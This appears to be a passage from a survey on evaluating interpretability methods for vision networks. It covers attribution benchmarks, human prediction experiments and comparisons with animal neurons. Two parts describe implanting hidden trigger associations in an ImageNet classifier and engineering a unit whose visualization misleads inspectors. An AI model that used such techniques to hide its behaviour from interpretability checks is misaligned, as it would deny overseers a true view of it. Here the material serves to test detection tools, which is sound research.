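*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) includes incomplete birds in training so that pictures with missing parts are familiar to the network. Its 50 species of cartoon bird share a neutral body but have different combinations of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. When a training picture lacks parts, every species that fits the remaining parts counts as a correct answer.

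For each map, Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution inside each part and compute three scores. Completeness measures whether the map marks the parts that are sufficient for the answer and leaves out those that don't matter. Contrastivity uses maps for two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the pictured bird, and checks whether each map favours the pair that species shares. Correctness compares each part's attribution with the fall in the model's output for the species when that part is removed. It equals ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the two, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation on average.

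The table converts their correctness scores back to ρ.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

No combination of network and method scored above 0.58. Integrated Gradients had completeness scores of 0.86 to 0.95 and contrastivity scores of 0.91 to 0.98, so it was much better at finding the relevant parts than at ranking them. BagNet had the best overall score. Heatmaps suit it unusually well because it classifies small patches of the picture separately and adds up the results.

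Removing parts one at a time can miss redundant evidence, just as ablating units one at a time can. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness score assumes each part acts separately.

Grid tests plant the answer in a known location. A researcher arranges, say, four photographs of different categories in a two-by-two grid and measures how much of the attribution map for "dog" falls in the dog's cell. In an ordinary network every cell can influence the dog score, so attribution elsewhere isn't necessarily wrong. In a stricter version, the researcher cuts connections in the network so that only one cell can affect the score, which makes any attribution outside that cell an error. Hesse and colleagues point out that grids are unlike the training pictures, but this matters less in the strict version, because the disconnected cells can't affect the score whatever the input. Neither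 version tests whether the map highlights the right thing within the cell.

### Separating salience from usefulness

Many planted cues are easy to see, so a method may highlight them simply because they stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a pale, translucent watermark and 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the dataset, with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. For each version, they trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starts per split.

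Networks trained with the watermark mostly on dogs had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures (guessing gives 0.5). Their AUC fell to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals, so they had learned to use it. Networks trained with the watermark equally common on both animals had an AUC of 0.89 on both sets of test pictures.

Clark and colleagues then made maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. Their score is the average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermarked area, divided by the average over the whole picture. If maps reflect usefulness, the score should be much higher for networks that learned to associate the watermark with dogs. If the watermark acts as a suppressor, which a network must recognise to discount, the balanced networks should score high too. If novelty matters most, only networks that never saw the watermark should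 score high. If salience matters most, all three kinds of network should score high, but only when the watermark is present.

The table shows the averages for cat pictures with the watermark. The last two rows don't involve a network, so their values are the same in every column.

| Method | Trained with watermark mostly on dogs | Trained with it equally on both | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
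| Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP with a small added constant | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP with separate weights for positive and negative contributions | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.97 and 1.24. Across all pictures and training versions, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the score, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been useful or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

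As a further control, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well. But Gradient SHAP and the first version of LRP now gave the area less attribution when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network and showed no clear change for the third. Deconvolution, the other version of LRP and the edge filter still gave it more attribution.

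Some of this reversal comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose a watermark pixel has the value 0.9 and the network's score rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in that value. With a baseline of 0, the pixel's attribution is 0.45. Under the reversed code, the pixel has the value 0.1 and an equivalent network has a slope of −0.5, so the attribution is −0.05. A black dog similarly loses attribution under a black baseline because its pixels are close to the baseline value.

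A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. In one version of the data, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were brighter. Networks trained on this version scored 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the category. Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness values more attribution in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Deconvolution gave them more attribution in both brightened and darkened pictures, but only when lightness had predicted the category in training, as a good method should.

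Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps depend mainly on what stands out in the test picture. They say usefulness and novelty also have some effect. Every method scored highest on networks trained without the watermark. These networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it influenced their answers. A map that marks the watermark may therefore be faithful to the network, even though the watermark is unrelated to the category. But a bright watermark on a map doesn't show that the network learned it as a shortcut.

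The study also leaves out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the two methods that passed the scrambled-weights test. It uses only small convolutional networks and runs the attribution methods only with their default settings. It discards the signs of the attributions, which may have hidden some differences, as taking absolute values did for Integrated Gradients in the scrambled-weights test.

### Benchmarks with conspicuous cues

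These results weaken the evidence from any benchmark that rewards a method for marking something conspicuous. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, SHAP did best on watermarks, especially large ones, as one would expect if their conspicuousness had helped it. Clark and colleagues raise the same doubt about a well-known 2019 finding, in which LRP marked a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark predicted the category, but LRP might have marked it even if it had not. Clark and colleagues call for planted cues that blend into their surroundings.

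Salience is less likely to distort comparisons that keep the picture the same. In FunnyBirds, salience could raise the completeness score, because the parts differ from the neutral body in shape and colour. But it can't make an attribution map for the same picture give more weight to one pair of parts for one species and to another pair for a second species. Yang and Kim's comparison of two networks has the same advantage. Other benchmarks could include an edge filter and a network trained on data in which the cue was useless.

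### Finding an association implanted in a network

Attribution maps can reveal a cue only in pictures that contain it. Feature synthesis might find one without such pictures. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by implanting 12 associations in an ImageNet classifier, each linking a trigger to an unrelated category. Four triggers were small patches, four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which was linked to "cicada". The patches produced the implanted category on 92% to 98% of test pictures, the styles on 82% to 100%, and the objects on only 31% to 43%.

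Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis tools and two new ones. For each tool, 100 people saw ten synthesized images per association and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. Several of the most successful tools search for image patches that can fool the classifier. Visualizations made with the Fourier method gave no convincing evidence of success, and no tool reliably revealed the styles. People did best on average when they saw the images from all nine tools, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

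Visualizing hidden units helped less than visualizing the output unit for the target category. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and visualized the ten that raised the category's score most. They suggest that the network recognised the triggers through patterns across many units, and that single units distracted people with irrelevant features. They didn't test directions, so a direction could still represent the trigger.

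A failure in this benchmark also doesn't mean the synthesised image is wrong. A fork that triggers the answer "cicada" on 31% of pictures is a real cause of that answer, but the image that most activates the cicada unit may well show a cicada instead.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution tools on pictures that already contained one of the patches, and correlated each attribution map with the patch's location. Most tools had trouble beating an edge detector. A patch is conspicuous enough to find without any information from the network, so a map that does no better than an edge detector provides little evidence about what the network uses.

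### Cues that work in unplanned ways

Planted associations may be easier to find than natural faults. Casper and colleagues note that implanting tends to produce unusually strong associations, and Zhou and colleagues assign labels by coin toss, which leaves the planted feature as the only evidence for the label. A network trained on ordinary photographs may instead combine many weak cues, none of which is necessary.

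The network may also learn something other than the intended cue. Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of their patches because the network might otherwise have responded to the sharp edges instead of the pictures inside. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. They found that a network trained on these pictures could classify accurately from the animal alone, the background alone or both. The benchmark's designers counted only attribution to the background as correct, so they could have wrongly rejected a map that marked the dog.

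Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method on a network known to rely on a particular cue before using it on the network of interest. The methods' success varied so much between cues that the test cue should resemble the suspected fault. For example, a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a slight shift in colour.

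## Experiments in which people use the explanations

Someone who understands a feature should be able to predict how it will respond to a new picture. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed this kind of test in 2017 under the name "forward simulation", in which a person sees an input and an explanation and guesses what the model will compute. A survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), expresses the idea as a score called explanation utility:

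utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

An explanation's utility is the accuracy people reach with it minus their accuracy without it. If they are right 75% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it, its utility is 0.15. Accuracy without the explanation is subtracted because people can often guess well from the pictures alone. This test is more demanding than judging whether a feature's exemplars look alike. It also differs from asking people to recognise metamers, which shows whether they share a network's invariances.

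### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of how well people can predict the activations of hidden units. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activate it least. The references were either all photographs or all synthesised by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

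Ten people answered correctly on 82% of trials when the reference images were synthesised and 92% when they were photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. Photographs also made them more confident and, when they were right, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthesised images. With all 18 references, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesised images.

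Borowski and colleagues had included the exemplar photographs only as a baseline. They acknowledge that exemplars might seem to have an unfair advantage, because the pictures participants choose between are also photographs with extreme activations, but reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. Exemplars may also help participants match incidental details. If all of a dog unit's exemplars show dogs on grass, the correct photograph probably does too, so a participant can choose correctly by matching the grass. Synthesised images are meant to leave out such details, but leaving them out doesn't improve participants' scores on this task.

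### Predicting what a covered patch changes

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that people cannot solve just by matching whole pictures. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two versions, each with part of the image covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide. In one version, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where the activation stayed highest. Participants saw both versions and chose the one with the higher activation. For example, if a unit responds to dogs and the photograph shows a dog on grass, the right choice is the version with the grass covered.

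Without references, people were right 60% of the time. With nine synthesised images, they were right about 67% of the time, a utility of only 0.07. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Each condition had 50 participants, and the four kinds of reference did not differ significantly.

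The small gain over no references is less impressive when compared with the results of simple rules. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible scores 63%, as does always choosing the one whose square hides the less varied part of the picture. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants.

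The square has a fixed size and may not fit the part of the picture that drives the unit, which limits how well anyone could do the task. The study also tested only one network and one synthesis method. Still, it found no evidence that synthesised images give the special causal insight claimed for them.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Larger networks might have units that are easier to understand, since they can give more features a unit of their own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the original task of choosing between two photographs. Their nine networks ranged from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. They picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people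 judge each unit.

With exemplars, people scored about 80% for every network. They did not score higher for larger networks or those trained on more data, and they scored slightly lower for the newest designs than for Inception-V1, though most differences between networks were not significant. Exemplars helped people more than synthesised images did in every comparison. Adversarial training made ResNet-50's synthesised images more helpful, but still less helpful than exemplars.

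A score of 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because they had to choose between the most and least activating images in ImageNet. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers kept the same reference images but had people choose between images with less extreme activations. Accuracy with exemplars dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the 95th and 85th. Accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile. The units people understood best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder tasks. CLIP-Dissect's word labels were also less reliable for images that activated a unit less strongly.

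### Replacing participants with a similarity measure

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaces the participants with a program. The program uses a separate network to measure how similar each of the two photographs is to a unit's nine exemplars, then chooses the photograph with the closest match. On ResNet50, the program's results agreed with people's fairly well in early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71, but less well in later ones.

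Klindt and colleagues then compared units with directions found by clustering an early layer's activations. The top-activating images for these directions resembled one another more than those for units did. Human scores existed only for units, so only the similarity measure supports the advantage of directions.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, improved the program by using DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgments. For each of the two photographs, they subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating references from its average similarity to the strongly activating ones. If the results are Δ₊ for the correct photograph and Δ₋ for the other, the estimated probability of a right answer is

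p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ₊ − Δ₋)/α))

with α = 0.16. Suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other has 0.35 and 0.4. Then Δ₊ is 0.3, Δ₋ is −0.05 and p is about 0.90. The average of p over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. The published formula multiplies by α instead of dividing by it, but then no score could exceed about 0.66, and the paper reports scores of 0.99.

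The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy across units. Noise in the human data limits any such correlation to about 0.82, so there was little room for improvement. In a stricter test, the researchers used the program to pick the 42 untested units it predicted would be easiest and the 42 it predicted would be hardest in each of two networks, then ran the experiment with 236 new participants. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard. The researchers also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and networks that classify images more accurately tended to have lower scores.

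The program's success also raises doubts about whether the task measures understanding of a unit. The program uses only the images and does not identify what the unit detects, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the noise allows. Participants may therefore also be comparing pictures by overall resemblance. If so, a high score shows only that the images at each end of a unit's range look alike.

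### Right answers from uninformative references

Participants can also succeed by elimination. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, participants can correctly pick the other without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues tested how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images should reveal little or nothing about what the unit detects, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

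The new baseline was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials with 46 people), both significantly above chance. In the comparison of nine networks, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting these baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

The reversal holds only if subtracting the baseline is the right correction. Another correction assumes that people who understand a unit always answer correctly and everyone else is right at the baseline rate b. The share who understand is then (accuracy − b)/(1 − b), which is 23/40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32, so the networks are practically equal by this measure. The control still shows that raw scores cannot rank networks that are only a few points apart.

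### Asking where and what

Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two pictures with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised classifiers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses.

The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on patches from each network's final layers. To compare features with similar roles, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every network and chose the three features that contributed most to a classifier's output for each photograph. For each feature, participants saw an image synthesised with MACO, nine exemplars, and RISE heatmaps marking where the feature was active in the exemplars. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers some 13,400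 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

In the "where" task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on p, the share of the photograph with a lower heatmap value than the clicked spot, and on m, the share that lies below the heatmap's average:

- if p is below m, score = 0.5 × p/m
- otherwise, score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m)

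Suppose 70% of a photograph lies below the average. A click on a spot that exceeds 85% of the photograph scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75, and a click on a spot that exceeds only 35% scores 0.25.

In the "what" task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A description's plausibility is its average CLIP similarity to small crops of the exemplars, taken around the point where the feature is most active. Descriptions of unrelated features score 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives each network's scores, with the "where" score out of 100.

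| Network | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better on both tasks than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last on the "where" task and on agreement. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

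The "where" score compares each click with an attribution map, so an error in the map can lower the score of a good click. To check this, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from HSIC, another method that alters the picture and observes the effect. ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but DINOv3 was close behind with 72.4 and CLIP had 72.2. ViT-S fell to fourth with 69.2. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71, which is not significant with six networks. Colin and colleagues conclude that the broad order holds, but the lead of supervised networks looks much less certain. HSIC and RISE could also share errors, since both rely on altered pictures.

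Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance on this scale, but random clicks would average 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.4 in the example above. The score also doesn't correct for where people would click without the explanation. Someone who ignored it and clicked on the main object might do quite well, especially for networks trained to name that object.

Plausibility has a similar limitation. It compares a description with pictures rather than with the feature itself, so it can't separate things that always appear together. With six other image-and-text networks in place of CLIP, ViT-B still ranked above the foundation models and SigLIP still ranked last, so the result doesn't depend on CLIP's own biases. The instability of sparse autoencoders doesn't seem to explain the "where" results either. When the researchers retrained each autoencoder, 50% to 84% of the features had a match in the new set.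 Counting only the matched features changed no network's score by more than 3.3 points.

### What went with a high score

Across the six networks, neither task's scores correlated significantly with accuracy on ImageNet, on labelling the regions of a scene, or on telling which patches belong to the same object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated, but six networks are too few to show that. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for ImageNet accuracy and between −0.54 and −0.77 for region labelling, which would be substantial if they held up in a larger sample. The automated scores for 835 networks also show a trend in the same direction.

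The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's heatmap is concentrated on a small part of the picture. For a heatmap x with n pixels, the measure is

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

With four pixels, H is 0 if all have the same value, about 0.59 if two are equal and the other two are 0, and 1 if only one is nonzero. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the "where" score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A feature that responds to one spot gives people a definite place to look. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures. However, the locality values, the heatmaps that participants studied and the standard for their clicks all came from RISE maps, which may account for some of the correlation.

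Networks also scored higher if they matched people's judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 for all three measures on one dataset, but 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant on a second. Matching people's judgments of fine differences, such as those between two butterfly species, didn't predict the scores, and neither did attending to the same parts of a picture as people do.

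### Attribution maps and a classifier's decisions

Borowski and colleagues reviewed experiments on explanations of a model's final answers, including attribution maps. As of 2020, slightly more studies had found a benefit than had found no clear effect or harm. This count is weak evidence about any particular kind of map because the studies used different tasks and covered text and tables as well as images. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, every participant saw the heatmaps together with the exemplars and the synthesised image, so the experiment didn't measure how much the heatmaps alone helped.

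Automatic tests of maps cannot settle the question either. Borowski and colleagues cite Biessmann and Refiano (2019), who found that quality scores computed without people did not match human rankings of explanations. In HIVE (2022), a framework for evaluating visual explanations, Kim and colleagues also argued for testing on people, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adopted that view when they compared networks.

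Whether an explanation helps depends on the person's task. An attribution map could help someone predict a model's wrong answer without showing them how to fix it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a separate score, debugging utility, as the share of a model's errors that people fix with an explanation minus the share they fix without one.

Another question is whether explanations help people know when to distrust a classifier. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 pictures. Without attribution maps, a person accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, judging 80 pictures correctly. With maps, the person accepts 78 right answers but rejects only 2 wrong ones, again judging 80 correctly. The person now accepts 18 of the classifier's 20 mistakes, up from 10. Overall accuracy would not show this change, and a measure of trust would show it as an improvement.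 Researchers therefore need to report results separately for pictures the classifier gets right and pictures it gets wrong.

### Useful explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can help people predict a network's output without being faithful to how the network works. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by the grass around them, but the attribution map always marks the dog. A person who trusts the map will correctly predict "dog" as long as every dog stands on grass, and will be wrong only when the photo shows a dog indoors. Guided backpropagation could produce such a map, since it tends to outline the main object whatever the later layers do.

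Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a visualization of a doughnut. They added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised image, and passes on a feather unit's signal for photographs and a doughnut unit's signal for synthesised images. Replacing all the output units in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The visualization correctly shows a pattern that activates the unit, but a person who relied on it would look for doughnuts and do badly at predicting which photographs activate the unit.

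A test with people would show that the doughnut is misleading, because their predictions would fail on ordinary photographs. It would show that the dog map is misleading only if the researcher included dogs indoors and grass without dogs. The covered-patch experiment comes closest to including such cases, since it separates parts of a picture that normally appear together. Explanations helped people least in that experiment.

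## Comparing network features with neurons and behaviour in animals

Neuroscientists ask the same questions about neurons that interpretability researchers ask about units, but they have fewer ways to answer them. An animal can look at only a few thousand pictures in a session, its neurons respond a little differently each time it sees the same picture, and researchers cannot compute the gradient of a neuron's response with respect to the pixels. Some researchers therefore fit a network to the recordings and experiment on the network instead. Others test whether networks trained only to recognise objects learn the same visual features as animals.

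### Closing the loop

A closed-loop experiment has four steps:

1. Show an animal thousands of photographs and record the responses of many neurons.
2. Train a network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph.
3. Use gradient ascent to synthesise the image that the network predicts will activate a chosen neuron most.
4. Show this image to the same animal and record the same neuron again.

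Feature visualization doesn't need the last step, because a researcher can compute a unit's activation directly. A network fitted to a neuron's responses may predict them wrongly, especially for images unlike those it was trained on. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) calls this a major challenge, since networks fitted to responses to natural videos predict responses to synthetic stimuli poorly.

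Experiments in 2019 applied this design to five mice, recording from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Textbooks describe V1 neurons as detectors of Gabor patches, small patches of blurred stripes. The synthesised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their synthesised image than to the best Gabor patch, and 93 of these differences were significant. The synthesised image also drew a stronger response than the best of 5,000 photographs, cropped to the same area, in 114 of the 150. The experimenters had chosen neurons that responded reliably and that the network predicted reasonably well, so the results may not hold for all V1 neurons.

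Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network to make images that pushed the activity of chosen sites in macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway, beyond naturally occurring levels. The method also gave some independent control over groups of sites, although Bashivan and colleagues describe it as not yet perfect.

These results show that a synthesised pattern can cause a neuron's activity and not just reflect a quirk of the fitted network. They cover only the neuron's strongest responses, so the limits on predicting other responses from the extremes apply here too.

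### What a single neuron ignores

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for the image changes that a neuron tolerates, extending a method that Cadena and colleagues had used on network units. For each neuron in mouse V1, they synthesised 20 images that were as different as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of its maximum. When they tested the method on simulated cells with known invariances, the 20 images were almost identical for a cell that responds to stripes in one position, and showed the same stripes in different positions for a cell that responds to them in any position. Real neurons covered the whole range between these two cases.

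Many neurons had an invariance that Ding and colleagues describe as new. The receptive field of each of these neurons, the part of the picture that affects it, divides into two areas. In one area the neuron prefers a particular pattern in a fixed position, and in the other it responds to almost any crop of a preferred texture.

The researchers tested this description by making simpler images that fit it and comparing them with several alternatives. The table gives the responses they recorded in mice as a share of the response to the 20 varied images.

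| Images shown | Response |
|---|---|
| Best image with random changes, each closer to the best image than any varied image | 55% |
| Photographs closer to the best image than any varied image | 63% |
| Crops of one texture across the whole receptive field | 31% |
| Fixed pattern in one area, crops of a texture in the other | 86% |

The first two rows show that the neuron does not respond to every image resembling its best one, since it tolerates large changes of one kind but not smaller changes of other kinds. The last two rows support the division into two areas. The fitted network somewhat overestimates the tolerance. It predicted that the varied images would produce at least 85% of the response to the best image, but they produced 75%.

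Photographs alone would probably not have revealed this. The network predicted that only 0.006% of 41 million crops of natural images would activate a given neuron as strongly as the varied images did. Each mouse saw 5,100 photographs, which at that rate would include, on average, fewer than one such image per neuron.

Information that does not affect one neuron's response is still available to the animal from other neurons. A simple classifier using the responses of all the recorded neurons could tell which of two varied images a mouse was seeing with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Likewise, information that does not affect one network unit is still available from the rest of its layer.

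Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons help to separate objects from their backgrounds. They ran more than a million crops of bird photographs through the fitted network. For 51% of neurons, the bird's outline matched the neuron's two areas better in the crops with the highest predicted responses than in random crops, and for 5% it matched worse. But when they replaced the bird and background with stripes of different widths and orientations, one area matched the fine stripes and the other the coarse stripes, regardless of which filled the bird. A change from coarse to fine detail therefore seems to describe the neurons' content more accurately than an object's edge does, although the two often coincide in nature. They tested this only in the fitted network and did not show the bird pictures to mice.

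They also used a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with a map of the connections between its neurons. Neurons tended to be more invariant than the neurons that supplied their input. The weights provided the same kind of evidence for curve detectors, but the mouse data gives averages over many connections and doesn't explain how any one neuron gets its invariance.

### Discarding information or keeping it apart

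A visual system that recognises a cup from any angle could discard the angle, or it could encode the angle along a direction in its activations that doesn't interfere with the cup's identity. Neuroscientists call the second strategy factorisation. One measure of it is the share of the variation in activations caused by changing the angle that lies outside the directions in which other properties move the activations.

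Suppose a layer has two units, and swapping one object for another moves the activations along (1, 0). If turning the object moves them along (0, 1), factorisation is 1, and a later unit that takes input only from the first unit is unaffected by the angle. If turning the object moves them along (0.6, 0.8), then 0.6² = 0.36 of the resulting variation lies along the direction that distinguishes the objects, and factorisation is 0.64. If the layer were fully invariant to angle, turning the object would not change the activations.

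In macaques, both factorisation and invariance increase from V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area important for recognising objects. To separate their effects, researchers mathematically rotated the recorded responses so that object identity overlapped more with other properties, which reduced factorisation but left invariance unchanged. A decoder was then much worse at identifying the object, so invariance alone does not explain how well these areas support recognition.

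The same distinction helps to explain which networks predict brains well. Across 12 sets of neural and behavioural data from macaques and people, networks with more factorisation tended to make better predictions. Invariance to lighting and background was also associated with better predictions, but invariance to an object's pose or the camera's viewpoint was not. This is consistent with Feather and colleagues' suggestion that the brain represents pose separately from identity, and may be one reason people fail to recognise metamers from networks that discard more. The evidence is correlational and the networks differ in many other ways, although the result held when the researchers compared only networks with the same architecture.

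Rats provide a comparison with a simpler visual system. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, in *Prune and distill* (2022), used recordings from four visual areas of anaesthetised rats that were shown ten objects, each in 38 views. Earlier analysis of these recordings had shown that, from the first area to the last, single neurons carry less information about brightness and contrast and more about which object is present.

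Muratore and colleagues looked for the same trend in VGG-16. They measured how sensitive single units were to each property, again dividing mutual information by the property's entropy. In the trained network, sensitivity to brightness started low in the first layer and fell further. Sensitivity to contrast rose until the third convolutional layer, and sensitivity to edge orientation rose until the fifth. Both then fell below their levels in an untrained network, although many units together may still preserve the information. The rat data show no early rise, but they begin at V1 and so omit the retina and thalamus, where contrast detectors first appear.

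The researchers also compared intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points. If the responses of 200 neurons all lie along one curved line, their intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number gives the position on the line. In networks, the intrinsic dimension of object representations usually rises over the early layers and then falls. In the rats, it rose over the first three areas and fell in the fourth. With only four areas, this match is weak evidence by itself, since 6 of the 24 orderings of four values rise and then fall. But the ordering stayed the same however many neurons the researchers included, so it is unlikely to be due to which neurons they happened to sample.

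### Perceptual effects as tests

Many findings about human perception amount to claims about which pairs of images look more alike, and researchers can check such claims in any network by measuring distances between activations. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested a series of them. In the Thatcher effect, turning the eyes and mouth of a face upside down looks grotesque if the face is upright but hardly noticeable if the whole face is inverted. With d for the distance between the normal and the altered face, their index is

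(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

If the distances are 6 and 2, the index is 4/8 = 0.5. The index is positive for people. For raw pixels it is 0, because inverting both pictures doesn't change how much their pixels differ.

The table compares VGG-16 before and after training on ImageNet.

| Effect in people or monkeys | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Thatcher effect | No | In some layers, but not the last two |
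| Left-right mirror images look more alike than upside-down ones | No | Yes |
| The response to several objects is the average of the responses to each | Yes | Approximately |
| Neurons that are selective among textures are also selective among shapes | Yes | Yes, in later layers |
| Overall shape counts for more than small parts | Yes | No |

The Thatcher effect was much stronger in a network trained to recognise faces, so the training task can determine whether an effect appears. The trained VGG-16 also did not process three-dimensional shape or partly hidden objects the way people do. Its accuracy dropped by 27% when an object appeared in unusual surroundings, such as a hatchet in a supermarket instead of a forest, compared with drops of 13% and 14% in two experiments with people.

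The network with random weights shows why these tests need a control. Like monkey neurons, its units average their responses to several objects. The averaging is perfect only because nearly every image activates the network in the same way. If a unit has an activation of 3 for a dog, a car and a picture of both, the combined response is the average of the other two. A property shared with the brain is informative only if the network also distinguishes between images, and it is evidence about training only if the untrained network lacks it.

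### Texture and shape

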